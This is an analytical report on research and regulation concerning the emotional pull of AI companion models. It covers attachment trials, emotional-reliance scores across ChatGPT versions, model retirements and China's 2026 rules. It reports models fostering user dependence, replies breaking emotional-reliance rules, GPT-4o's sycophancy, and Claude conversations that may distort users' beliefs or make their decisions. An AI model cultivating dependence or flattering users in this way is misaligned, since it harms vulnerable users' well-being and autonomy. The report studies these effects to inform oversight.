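The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the researchers tested no values of λ between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. Attachment could be greatest at 0.3 or 0.7. The peak may also lie elsewhere for people who choose a romantic companion app, because they have sought out behaviour that a random sample of British adults might find strange. The typical 2025 model, at about λ = 0.28, is probably still below the peak, where a little more warmth means more attachment. A cap that ruled out only the most extreme behaviour would still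 allow models at the peak.

### One extra person in 23

Because an average can hide a minority who react strongly, Kirk and colleagues looked at how each person's liking for the model and distress at separation changed over the month. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more without becoming more distressed at separation. The remaining 23% came to like it less but grew more distressed, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

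To compare the versions, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who would have to receive the riskier treatment for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (rate with the riskier treatment − rate with the safer one)

If 21% of people given a cold version showed the pattern and 25.4% of people given a warm version did, the difference would be 4.4 percentage points, or one extra person for about every 23 given the warm version (1 ÷ 0.044). The published figure for warm versions compared with cold ones is 23. The figure was 11 when people who had a warm version and discussed emotional topics were compared with people who had a cold version and discussed politics.

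"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They did not diagnose anyone, and a person would fit the pattern if their sadness rose and their ratings fell even slightly. If both trends went up or down at random, about a quarter of people would fit it by chance, so the overall 23% does not show that this share of participants was becoming dependent.

The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, but it is weak for the first comparison. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase, and got a p-value of 0.025. That implies a conventional 95% confidence interval from no effect to about one extra person in every 11. The combined result is stronger, since the same reasoning gives an interval from about one extra person in 40 to one in 6.

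### No measurable change in well-being

After a month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. This rules out a sizeable average benefit or harm, at least over four weeks at this level of use.

People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, by about 2.5 points more than after a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. In a non-randomised comparison with people who had only one session, the political group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations replaced something more useful.

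The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can raise attachment, but not that the extra attachment damaged anyone's health, which complicates the case for a potency limit.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

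The results look quite different from Kirk and colleagues'. After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence with either voice than with text. They also found slightly less when people discussed personal topics than when they could choose any topic, whereas Kirk and colleagues' British participants relied more on the model when they discussed their own lives.

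The trial's design could explain this. The text version was meant as the control, but a classifier labeled 47% of its messages empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The trial therefore compared voice with text more than it compared levels of warmth.

People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and to the text version for 4.4. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by getting them to talk for longer, adjusting for time removes part of the effect that a regulator would want to measure. This may be why a later summary of the trial reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

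The team's dependence questionnaire measures distress at separation and need for the chatbot. Most people scored near the bottom, and the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. They first answered it after a week of use. The analysis adjusts for that first score, so it would miss any difference that had already appeared by then.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for the trial completed it. If people who disliked their version were more likely to leave, the people remaining in each group would no longer be comparable.

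Both trials show that a more human-like model does not always cause more attachment. Neither shows that a warmer model leaves people clearly better or worse off. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks of the American trial, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review by De Freitas, describes a smaller trial that did include people without a chatbot. The trial randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which suggests that people may keep returning to something without being attached to it.

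### What ordinary use adds

Trials can miss the heaviest users, because most participants use the chatbot little more than the required minimum. Phang and colleagues therefore also studied people who had chosen how much to use ChatGPT. They ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as users seeking support or ChatGPT using pet names. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, any given sign was rare in most users' conversations, but a small number of users had one in more than half of theirs.

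An average could easily miss such a group. If a new version raised the separation distress of one user in a hundred by 60 points and left everyone else's unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.6 points.

Comparing the users of two products can mislead, because different kinds of people may choose each one. In everyday conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice mode as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more of these signs. They conclude that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

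Research on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, has the same limitation. For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult users, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner". Intensive users tended to report higher well-being, while people who used the app for companionship reported lower well-being. People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to use it for companionship.

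The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is stronger than the survey supports. Companions might lower well-being, or unhappy people might seek them out, and Zhang and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a later study by the same team, surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People with strong social engagement with AI at the start tended to keep it up, and those who did reported lower well-being, even after accounting for how they had felt a year earlier. Most of this association was linked to spending less time with other people in person.

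That fits the worry that AI companions displace human company, but the effects that occurred through sustained use were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell which came first, talking more to the chatbot or seeing less of friends. They also could not see whether Character.AI had changed its models during the year, so no one could attribute any harm to a particular version.

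Loneliness and seeking companionship from chatbots may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Folk and Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) writes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the results suggest loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. Following people for a year gives better evidence on the order of events than a single survey does, but something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

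Attachment may also have benefits. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which people more attached to their AI companions reported higher well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. A regulator who treated all attachment as harmful would overlook the association with higher well-being.

### Which measure a regulator could use

In drug trials, an endpoint is the outcome used to judge whether a treatment has worked. A limit on emotional pull would also need an endpoint, and several of the outcomes measured in the studies could serve as one.

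| Possible endpoint | Result so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress, self-reported | 6 points higher with warm versions | A single question with an obvious purpose |
| Emotional dependence questionnaire | Average of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Most people score near the minimum |
| Choosing to say goodbye | 44% after a month | Common with the coldest version too |
| Time spent | 4.4 minutes a day with text, 6.2 with an engaging voice | Counts every kind of use alike |
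| Well-being questionnaires | No difference between warm and cold | May change too slowly for a short trial |

Time spent is easy to record and hard for users to misreport, but it can give the wrong ranking of which models cause the most attachment. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people spent the most time with the engaging voice, yet the text version had the highest dependence scores after adjustment for time spent. A regulator who counted minutes would have restricted the engaging voice, even though the questionnaire gave more reason to worry about the text version. Among Character.AI users, too, intensive use was associated with higher well-being, except in people who used it for companionship.

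The goodbye choice is appealing because it measures what people do rather than what they say. But each person's final decision is a single yes or no, and the results don't rise steadily with attachment. A company could fail the test because its model was irresistible or because it was cold enough to leave people hurt.

Separation distress is currently the best candidate for measuring attachment. Kirk and colleagues chose it as their core measure before the trial began, it changed when they randomly varied the model, and it is close to what people usually mean by attachment. But it covers only part of the idea. Harvard's summary of De Freitas's work lists three other markers: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from them to manage alone. Kirk and colleagues' questions touch on the first two but barely on the third, which may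 separate a supportive bond from a dependent one.

Some of the study's other questions would make poor endpoints. Its reliance measure records whether people have acted on the AI's advice, but people can follow useful advice, such as a cookbook's, without being attached to its source. Feeling understood fell over the month while distress rose, so an attachment score combining the two could stay flat even as both changed.

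A better test would ask several questions about separation and also measure what participants do when they aren't paid. For example, researchers could leave the model available for a month after payments stop and record who comes back and what they use it for. They would also need to report how many people score very high, because Phang and colleagues found a small group of heavy users. Well-being would be more useful as a safety check than as the endpoint, since a model could greatly increase attachment long before any effect on health became visible.

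### Who and what the trials left out

Participants in both four-week trials were adults paid to talk to a model they had not chosen. Someone who downloads a companion app after a bereavement has a reason to become attached that most of these participants lacked. But payment also kept participants talking to versions they might have abandoned after a day, which could make an unappealing model seem to have more emotional pull than it would outside a study.

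Participants also used the model little. Those who completed all of Kirk and colleagues' sessions talked to it for at most about three hours and twenty minutes in a month. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening reaches that total on the second day. The trial cannot show whether attachment levels off or keeps growing with heavier use.

Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The team needed an open model because using a steering vector requires access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to outsiders. People might enjoy talking to a more capable model more at the same level of warmth, so the size of the effect, and possibly the position of the peak, could differ.

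Both trials and the Character.AI surveys included only adults. Parents and legislators worry most about teenagers, and results for adults may not apply to teenagers. A trial that gave teenagers a model designed to make them attached would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead study teenagers who already use companion models, perhaps by randomly assigning some of them a colder version to see whether their attachment falls.

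## Comparing one version with the next

Between November 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI released seven versions of ChatGPT's everyday model, including two updates that kept the existing name. A new one arrived about every six weeks on average, which leaves little time to recruit people, run a four-week trial and analyse the results. A regulator would probably have to compare most versions with automated scores and save trials for the largest changes.

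### What has to stay the same

Two scores are comparable only if both models faced the same prompts, grader and settings. In October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on OpenAI's emotional reliance test. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 0.688 for the same version. The reported share of rule-breaking replies fell from 49% to 31%, although the model was the same. OpenAI had warned that the test was new and might change. Comparing a November score with an October one could have led a reader to mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model.

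Changing the grader can matter just as much. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who became steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 messages. Two graders, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0 (sets a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). Claude gave 52% of replies a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% a 0. The average score was 0.60 with Claude and 1.26 with GPT-5.2. That gap is about four times the difference between the two versions of Grok in the study, so a company that switched graders between releases could easily hide a real change or report a false one.

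The graders still ranked the eight models in almost the same order. They agreed much less on whether a particular kind of pressure from the user changed a particular model's replies, reaching different verdicts in 10 of 24 cases. The similar rankings suggest that a rule requiring a new version to be no worse than the old one would depend less on the choice of grader than a fixed ceiling would. But the eight models came from four companies and differed widely. Successive versions from one company are usually closer together, so their order is less certain.

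The test settings also need to stay the same from one version to the next. OpenAI runs its safety tests at each model's lowest reasoning setting, because most people use ChatGPT that way, and without the app's extra safeguards. Both choices are reasonable, but a company that changed either of them between two versions would no longer be comparing the models alone. Models also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a careful test would collect several replies to each prompt.

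Retesting an unchanged reference model can show whether the test itself has shifted. If the reference model scores 4.0 one year and 4.5 the next, the test is producing scores half a point higher. If a product's score rose from 5.5 to 6.2 over the same period, only about 0.2 points of that rise would come from changes to the product.

This correction works only if the shift is the same for all models, but in the study by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.2 raised low scores more than high ones. Several reference models, ranging from cold to warm, would handle an uneven shift better. Kirk and colleagues' five versions of Llama could serve as these references, and anyone can keep a copy because Llama is an open model. OpenAI re-scores some of its earlier models with each release, which helps, but it uses the latest version of each, so those models may have changed too.

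### A hundred models from 2023 to 2025

The longest series on relationship-seeking comes from Kirk and colleagues. Across the 100 models they tested, scores on their 1–10 relationship-seeking scale rose by 0.95 points per year of release date (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model was at λ = 0.28, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.39.

Dividing the yearly rise by the 2.39 points that one unit of λ added to Llama's score puts it in units of λ:

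0.95 points a year ÷ 2.39 points per unit of λ ≈ 0.4 units of λ a year

At that rate, a typical model would take six to seven months to go from 0.28 to 0.5, the steering strength at which attachment peaked in the four-week trial.

The conversion is rough because its two figures come from different prompts and graders. The trend comes from 100 prompts graded by GPT-4.1, while the 2.39 figure comes from all 245 prompts in the test set, graded by GPT-4o. If a unit of λ equaled only 1.9 points with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same trend would equal 0.5 units a year. The median of 0.28 doesn't have this problem, because Kirk and colleagues scored Llama and the other models on the same prompts with the same grader.

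The release date of Llama-3.1-70B, July 2024, allows a loose check. The model is at λ = 0 by definition, so if it was typical of its time, a rise of 0.4 a year would put the typical model of mid-2025 at about 0.4, somewhat above the measured median.

The trend counts each model once, however many users it has, so it describes the models on offer rather than the ones people use. New companies with warmer models could also raise the average even if no company made its own models warmer, just as sinsemilla raised the average potency of cannabis. Kirk and colleagues deliberately included successive versions from the same developers, so a separate trend for each family of models would help show whether companies are making their own models warmer.

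Nobody appears to have extended the series to models released in 2026. The closest substitute is the study by Singh and colleagues. They tested models that consumers could use for free in April 2026, including an older and a newer version from both Google and xAI. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.80, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.82. The older Grok averaged 0.99, and the newer Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 0.82.

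The two Gemini averages are almost identical, but when the simulated user pushed for intimacy in every way at once, the score for accepting human traits rose faster with the newer model, by 0.34 points per exchange with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.15 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two pairs of models are too few to show whether the upward trend has continued. The test also measures something slightly different, since a model can go along with a user who wants a relationship without ever initiating one.

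### OpenAI's scores by version

OpenAI has published more scores for successive versions than most companies have. GPT-5's score on the fixed conversations rose from 0.507 to 0.976 between August and October 2025, which looks like an enormous improvement.

Part of the measured improvement may come from how the conversations were chosen, because a test built around older models' failures favours any model that fails on different conversations. Two equally good models might each fail on 10% of conversations, but on unrelated ones. If a company tests both on 100 conversations that the first failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%. GPT-5 also improved by other measures, including clinicians' ratings, but by less.

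The next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, did worse. In the November re-scoring, it scored 0.945, compared with 0.986 for the October version of GPT-5, so the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI called this a slight regression.

The table gives the scores from OpenAI's later test with simulated users, as published in three successive reports.

| Version | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
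|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | 0.976 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.952 | 0.992 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | – | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 0.965 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. GPT-5.2's rule-breaking share was 4.8% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and 0.8% two months later. The test or the model may have changed, or the simulated conversations may have gone differently.

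In the May column, the score falls from 0.995 for GPT-5.3 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the share of messages that broke the rules rose more than sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI reported that the difference was not statistically significant and that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments.

The August column also shows a drop in compliance, though a smaller one, with the share of rule-breaking messages rising from 1.3% to 3.5%. OpenAI's two updates to GPT-5.5 then brought the share down to about 1%, before it rose to 3.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described that model as largely comparable with its predecessor on this test. Either rise could be chance, but two in a row, each when a new main version replaced an old one, are harder to dismiss as chance.

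The series may not continue in this form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its results directly with scores that appear only in earlier reports. The card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests and reports that Astra did better on emotional reliance with users under 18. OpenAI can therefore show that one model improved on the last, but outsiders cannot combine these comparisons to learn how much ChatGPT has changed since 2025.

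### Sample size and margins

A "not significant" result can mean that two versions are alike or that the test was too small to tell them apart. If one version broke the rules in 1 of 200 independent messages and the next in 7 of 200, the p-value would be about 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. OpenAI's May report gives no sample size for its simulated conversations, so readers cannot tell which explanation applies.

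A standard formula gives the number of messages, n, that a test needs from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rule-breaking shares of the old and new versions. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.037, n is about 310.

That assumes independent messages, but a model that breaks a rule once is probably more likely to break it again in the same conversation. For conversations of m messages with a correlation of r between them, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so the test would need about 1,150 messages, or 115 conversations, from each version. OpenAI could easily run a test of this size. Detecting smaller changes takes far more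 data. A doubling from 0.5% to 1% would require about 4,700 independent messages per version.

For fixed prompts, OpenAI uses a more efficient method, the paired McNemar test. Both versions answer the same prompts, and the test uses only those that one version passed and the other failed. If the new version alone failed 30 prompts and the old one alone failed 10, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, however many prompts both passed. Pairing is difficult with simulated users.

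A regulator could avoid the ambiguity of "not significant" by setting, before the test, the largest increase it would accept, called the margin. The company would then have to show that any increase in the new version was no larger than the margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. A small sample would no longer help the company, because it would leave too much uncertainty to rule out an increase above the margin.

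With a margin of one percentage point, GPT-5.5 would have failed at any sample size, because its measured rise was 3.2 points. If a new version were truly no worse than GPT-5.3, and 0.5% of its messages broke the rules, the test would need roughly 780 independent messages from each model to give it an 80% chance of passing. A regulator that chose the margin after seeing the results could be tempted to pick one that produced the answer it wanted.

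Small increases could still add up, as they can under the tobacco rule of substantial equivalence. If relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year across OpenAI's seven versions, each would score only about 0.1 points above the last, and all would pass a limit that allowed increases of up to half a point. A regulator would therefore need to compare each new version with a fixed early one as well as with the one just before it.

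### Watching real conversations

Companies can also look for signs of attachment in everyday use. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that such signs appeared in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. Repeating this kind of estimate for each version would cover long relationships and unusual users that a scripted test misses.

The signs are so rare that a classifier's mistakes can hide a trend. Suppose 0.05% of users are very attached, and the classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.14% of users. If the number of very attached users then doubled, that figure would rise only to 0.18%, an increase of less than a third. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably, and that future figures may not be comparable with those it has already published.

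The share of flagged users could also rise because people were using ChatGPT for longer, whatever the reason, since someone who sends more messages has more chances to trigger the classifier.

Anthropic's researchers had many of these problems when they looked for a trend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or make personal decisions for them. They also looked for emotional attachment, one of several factors that could make such harm more likely. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, they found it in about one conversation in 1,200. This is not comparable with OpenAI's figures, which count users and messages and use a different definition.

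The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025, so they cannot show a trend. To track change over time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Both the warning signs and the factors that amplify them became more common, rising sharply around June 2025.

Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May is an obvious possible cause, but it probably doesn't explain the whole increase in warning signs, which built up over several months. A change caused by the models alone should have appeared quickly. Users were also discussing relationships and other sensitive subjects more often, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the warning signs became more common within those subjects too.

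The rise may also reflect changes among the people who left ratings. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Better models could also have produced part of the rise by making fewer ordinary mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 of the others disappear because users have less to complain about, the worrying share rises from 2% to 4% with no extra cases. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they cannot attribute the trend to any one cause.

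They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average conversation. A company that compared two versions by approval could therefore choose the more harmful one.

Random assignment would solve most of these problems, and companies already use it. Before releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave some users the new version and others the old one, then compared the share of undesired replies about emotional reliance. The results for GPT-5.1 Instant suggested a slight worsening but were inconclusive. For the slower GPT-5.1 Thinking, the live comparison showed a clear improvement, even though its score on the fixed conversations had fallen from 0.812 to 0.785. Both results could be right, because the fixed conversations are deliberately close to a worst case.

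OpenAI could use the same method to measure users' attachment instead of the model's replies. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% in the share of users who show attachment would take about 110,000 people per version. A university would struggle to recruit that many for a trial, but ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users.

### When a version disappears

When a company removes or changes a model that people are attached to, their reactions give outsiders a rare view of the bond. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the old model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Many of them protested and grieved again.

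Replika's users had gone through something similar in February 2023, when the app's maker, Luka, blocked erotic roleplay. People who had treated the chatbot as a partner wrote that it had turned cold overnight or that its personality had died. In March, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

These users reacted without being prompted by a questionnaire, and many had used the model for months or years, far longer than any trial has lasted. Singh and colleagues cite a study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, that also documented grief over version changes.

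But the number of people who grieve a version is a poor measure of its emotional pull. If a company withdrew one model after two years and another with the same pull after two months, far more users would grieve the first. Forum posts also come from the people who care most, and they don't show how many others switched without minding. By February 2026 most people had stopped using GPT-4o, and those who remained had gone out of their way to keep it. Their distress is weak evidence of how a typical new user would have reacted to the model.

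People who miss a familiar voice may later become just as attached to the new one. Some of GPT-4o's users may have missed its flattery, since The Decoder reports that GPT-5 is much less sycophantic. Some of Replika's users were angry because they had paid for a feature and lost it.

Replika is the more informative case because Luka reversed its change. Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom may stop the drug, see whether the symptom fades, and then see whether it returns when the patient takes the drug again. Luka similarly removed a feature and later restored it. If the same users became distressed after the removal and recovered after the restoration, the change probably caused their distress. But the comparison would still measure the pain of losing a companion, not how attached new users would become to the original version.

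Luka's cut-off date could have helped researchers compare the two versions. People who joined in the last days of January could return to the old version, while those who joined in the first days of February could not, and the two groups were probably otherwise much alike. With Luka's records, researchers could have compared how many people in each group were still using the app six months later, and how much they used it. A company planning to retire a model could do better by randomly assigning new accounts to the old or the new version for a few weeks beforehand. Nobody in either group would have lost a version they were used to, so a difference in attachment would come from the models.

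### Updates under one name, and added memory or voice

A test result is useful only if people know which version was tested. The original GPT-5.5 Instant broke OpenAI's emotional reliance rules in 3.5% of simulated messages, and the June update broke them in 1.1%, but both had the same name in ChatGPT. In August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two models at once, because OpenAI updated the model for ordinary chats but kept the July version in its coding tool. A regulator would need a date or unique identifier for every version, including minor updates.

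Outsiders could watch for unannounced changes by sending a model the same prompts every week and scoring its replies. A sudden jump in the score would suggest that the company had changed something, but wouldn't show what. The method is less reliable for emotional conversations, where it matters most. In 2025 OpenAI began redirecting some sensitive conversations to safer models, whichever model the user had started with, so someone who tested GPT-4o in the app with messages about loneliness might have received another model's replies.

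A company can also change the product without changing the model. In 2024, while testing GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI saw people form bonds with the model, and one person told it, "This is our last day together" (AllSides, *This is our last day together*, 2024). OpenAI also suggested that remembering details from earlier conversations could make people overly dependent. A text-only test of the model without memory would give the same score before and after a company added voice or memory to the product.

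Neither voice nor memory clearly raised attachment in the four-week trials, so these additions may matter less than OpenAI feared, at least over a month. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory did shift people's view of the AI about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend" on a 100-point scale. Warmth alone made the AI seem to remember more. Among people whose AI remembered nothing, those with warm versions rated its memory 13 points higher than those with cold versions did.

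Neither trial covers someone whose companion has two years of shared history. When that user gets a new version, the app keeps the old memories, and the new model may behave differently with them than it would on a blank account. To compare versions fairly, testers could give both the same invented history, perhaps a year of conversations with one user, and repeat the test with an empty memory. They would also have to test each personality the app offers, since a single version may now come with a friendly setting and a formal one.

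## What a limit could look like, and what the law now requires

Once a regulator can score each new version of a companion model, it has to decide what to do with the scores. The table shows four possible designs for a limit. Only limits on use exist in law so far.

| Design | Who tests | What the company submits | If a version fails | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling on a behaviour score | The company, with spot checks by a government laboratory | The version's identifier, its settings, and all replies and scores | The company cannot release it until it scores lower | The proposed US nicotine cap and Vermont's THC caps |
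| Limit on the rise from one version to the next | The company, testing old and new versions together | Replies and scores for both, and for a fixed early version | The company keeps the old version or changes the new one | Substantial equivalence for tobacco |
| Human trial above a screening score | The company screens, and independent researchers run the trial | Screening scores, then the full trial data | The company cannot release it | Premarket review of tobacco products |
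| Limit on the amount of use | The company's software counts time, and inspectors check the logs | Records of use | The company pays a fine and fixes the software | Limits on THC per package and cannabis per purchase |

A fixed ceiling is easy to explain but hard to set at the right level. Attachment peaked at a steering strength of about 0.5 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so a company that lowered a model from 1 to 0.5 to meet a ceiling might make people more attached to it. A regulator could stay below the peak by setting the ceiling at 0.3, but the median model of 2025 was already at 0.28, so nearly half the models on the market might have had to change.

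A limit on how much the score can rise between versions avoids the question of which level is dangerous, but it treats every company's starting point as acceptable. A company whose model scores 8 could release another that scores 8, while a rival whose model scores 4 would fail if its next one scored 5. A newcomer would have no earlier version to compare against, a problem e-cigarette makers also have under American tobacco law.

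A human trial measures emotional pull directly. Screening keeps the number of trials manageable, but it would miss models that charm people without scoring high for relationship-seeking. The regulator could catch some of these by also ordering trials of a few randomly chosen low-scoring versions.

A limit on use doesn't require measuring attachment, which explains much of its appeal to legislators. It also applies to the heaviest users, whom four-week trials mostly miss. But it doesn't restrict the model itself, so a company could keep making each permitted hour more compelling.

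### A worked decision

The numbers in this example, including the thresholds, are invented. A company wants to replace version A of its companion model with version B. The regulator lets a new version go on sale without a trial if it scores below 6.5 on a 1–10 relationship-seeking scale and the company can show that the new version scores no more than 0.3 points above its predecessor.

Both versions answer the same 1,600 prompts, and the same grader scores the replies. Version A averages 5.6 and version B 6.1, a difference of 0.5. The difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the margin of error on the average is

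1.96 × 2 ÷ √1,600 ≈ 0.1

The true difference probably lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Version B is under the ceiling, but it needs a trial because even the low end of that range exceeds 0.3.

Independent researchers randomly assign 2,800 new users, half to each version. After four weeks they measure separation distress from 0 to 100. The regulator will accept an increase of up to 3 points, half the gap that Kirk and colleagues found between warm and cold versions. Distress averages 39 with version A and 41 with version B. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the margin of error is

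1.96 × 28 × √(2 ÷ 1,400) ≈ 2.1

The increase could therefore be anything from about zero to 4.1 points. The company hasn't ruled out an increase of more than 3 points, so version B fails, even though the difference isn't statistically significant.

The researchers also find that 4% of people using version A and 6% of those using version B score above 80. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.6 points. The extra attachment may be concentrated in a small group, which strengthens the case for refusing the release.

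The company could pay for a larger trial, which might show that the true increase is below 3 points. Instead it makes version B less effusive. The score falls to 5.7, between 0 and 0.2 points above version A, and the company releases the revised version without a second trial. Because the score is only a proxy for attachment, a cautious regulator would ask for a follow-up study after release.

At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, five hours each from 2,800 people would cost about £168,000. Time would be a bigger obstacle than money for a company that releases a new version every six weeks.

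### People who are already attached

A fixed ceiling could force a company to make a model colder for people who already depend on it, and sudden changes to Replika and ChatGPT have distressed users. The regulator could apply the ceiling to new accounts immediately and give existing users longer. For example, existing users might keep the old version for six months, with advance notice of when it will change, and then move to the new level in four small steps over the next eight months.

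The FDA chose a single step for nicotine to limit compensation, but a single step may suit companions less well because the change itself can hurt people. Nobody appears to have compared sudden and gradual changes, though a company could do so by randomly assigning existing users to one or the other. The drawback of any phase-in is that the most attached people keep the warmest model longest. An exemption without an end date, like the one Luka gave Replika's older users in 2023, would let them keep it indefinitely.

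### China's Interim Measures

China, the European Union and a growing number of US states regulate companion models, but none appears to have set a numerical limit on emotional pull. The numbers in their laws concern hours of use, reminders, penalties and the size of the service.

China's rules address dependence most directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation of the final text.

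The Measures cover services to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as these involve no continuing emotional interaction. It isn't clear whether they cover a general-purpose assistant that some people use for spreadsheets and others confide in every night. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the definitions need improving. They also argue that the criterion for identifying vulnerable people is too narrow and should take mental health into account.

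Article 8 forbids providers from pleasing users so excessively that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 forbids providers from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Neither article defines dependence or sets a test for it. A provider could argue that Article 8 does not cover a user who is deeply attached but still sees friends, because it refers to damaged relationships as well as dependence.

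When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must warn them, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the replies come from AI. They must also remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. The full text of the rules applies this reminder to everyone, although the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as a duty towards dependent users only.

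Article 19 contains the easiest duty to test. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. An inspector could check this with the goodbye test that De Freitas and colleagues used.

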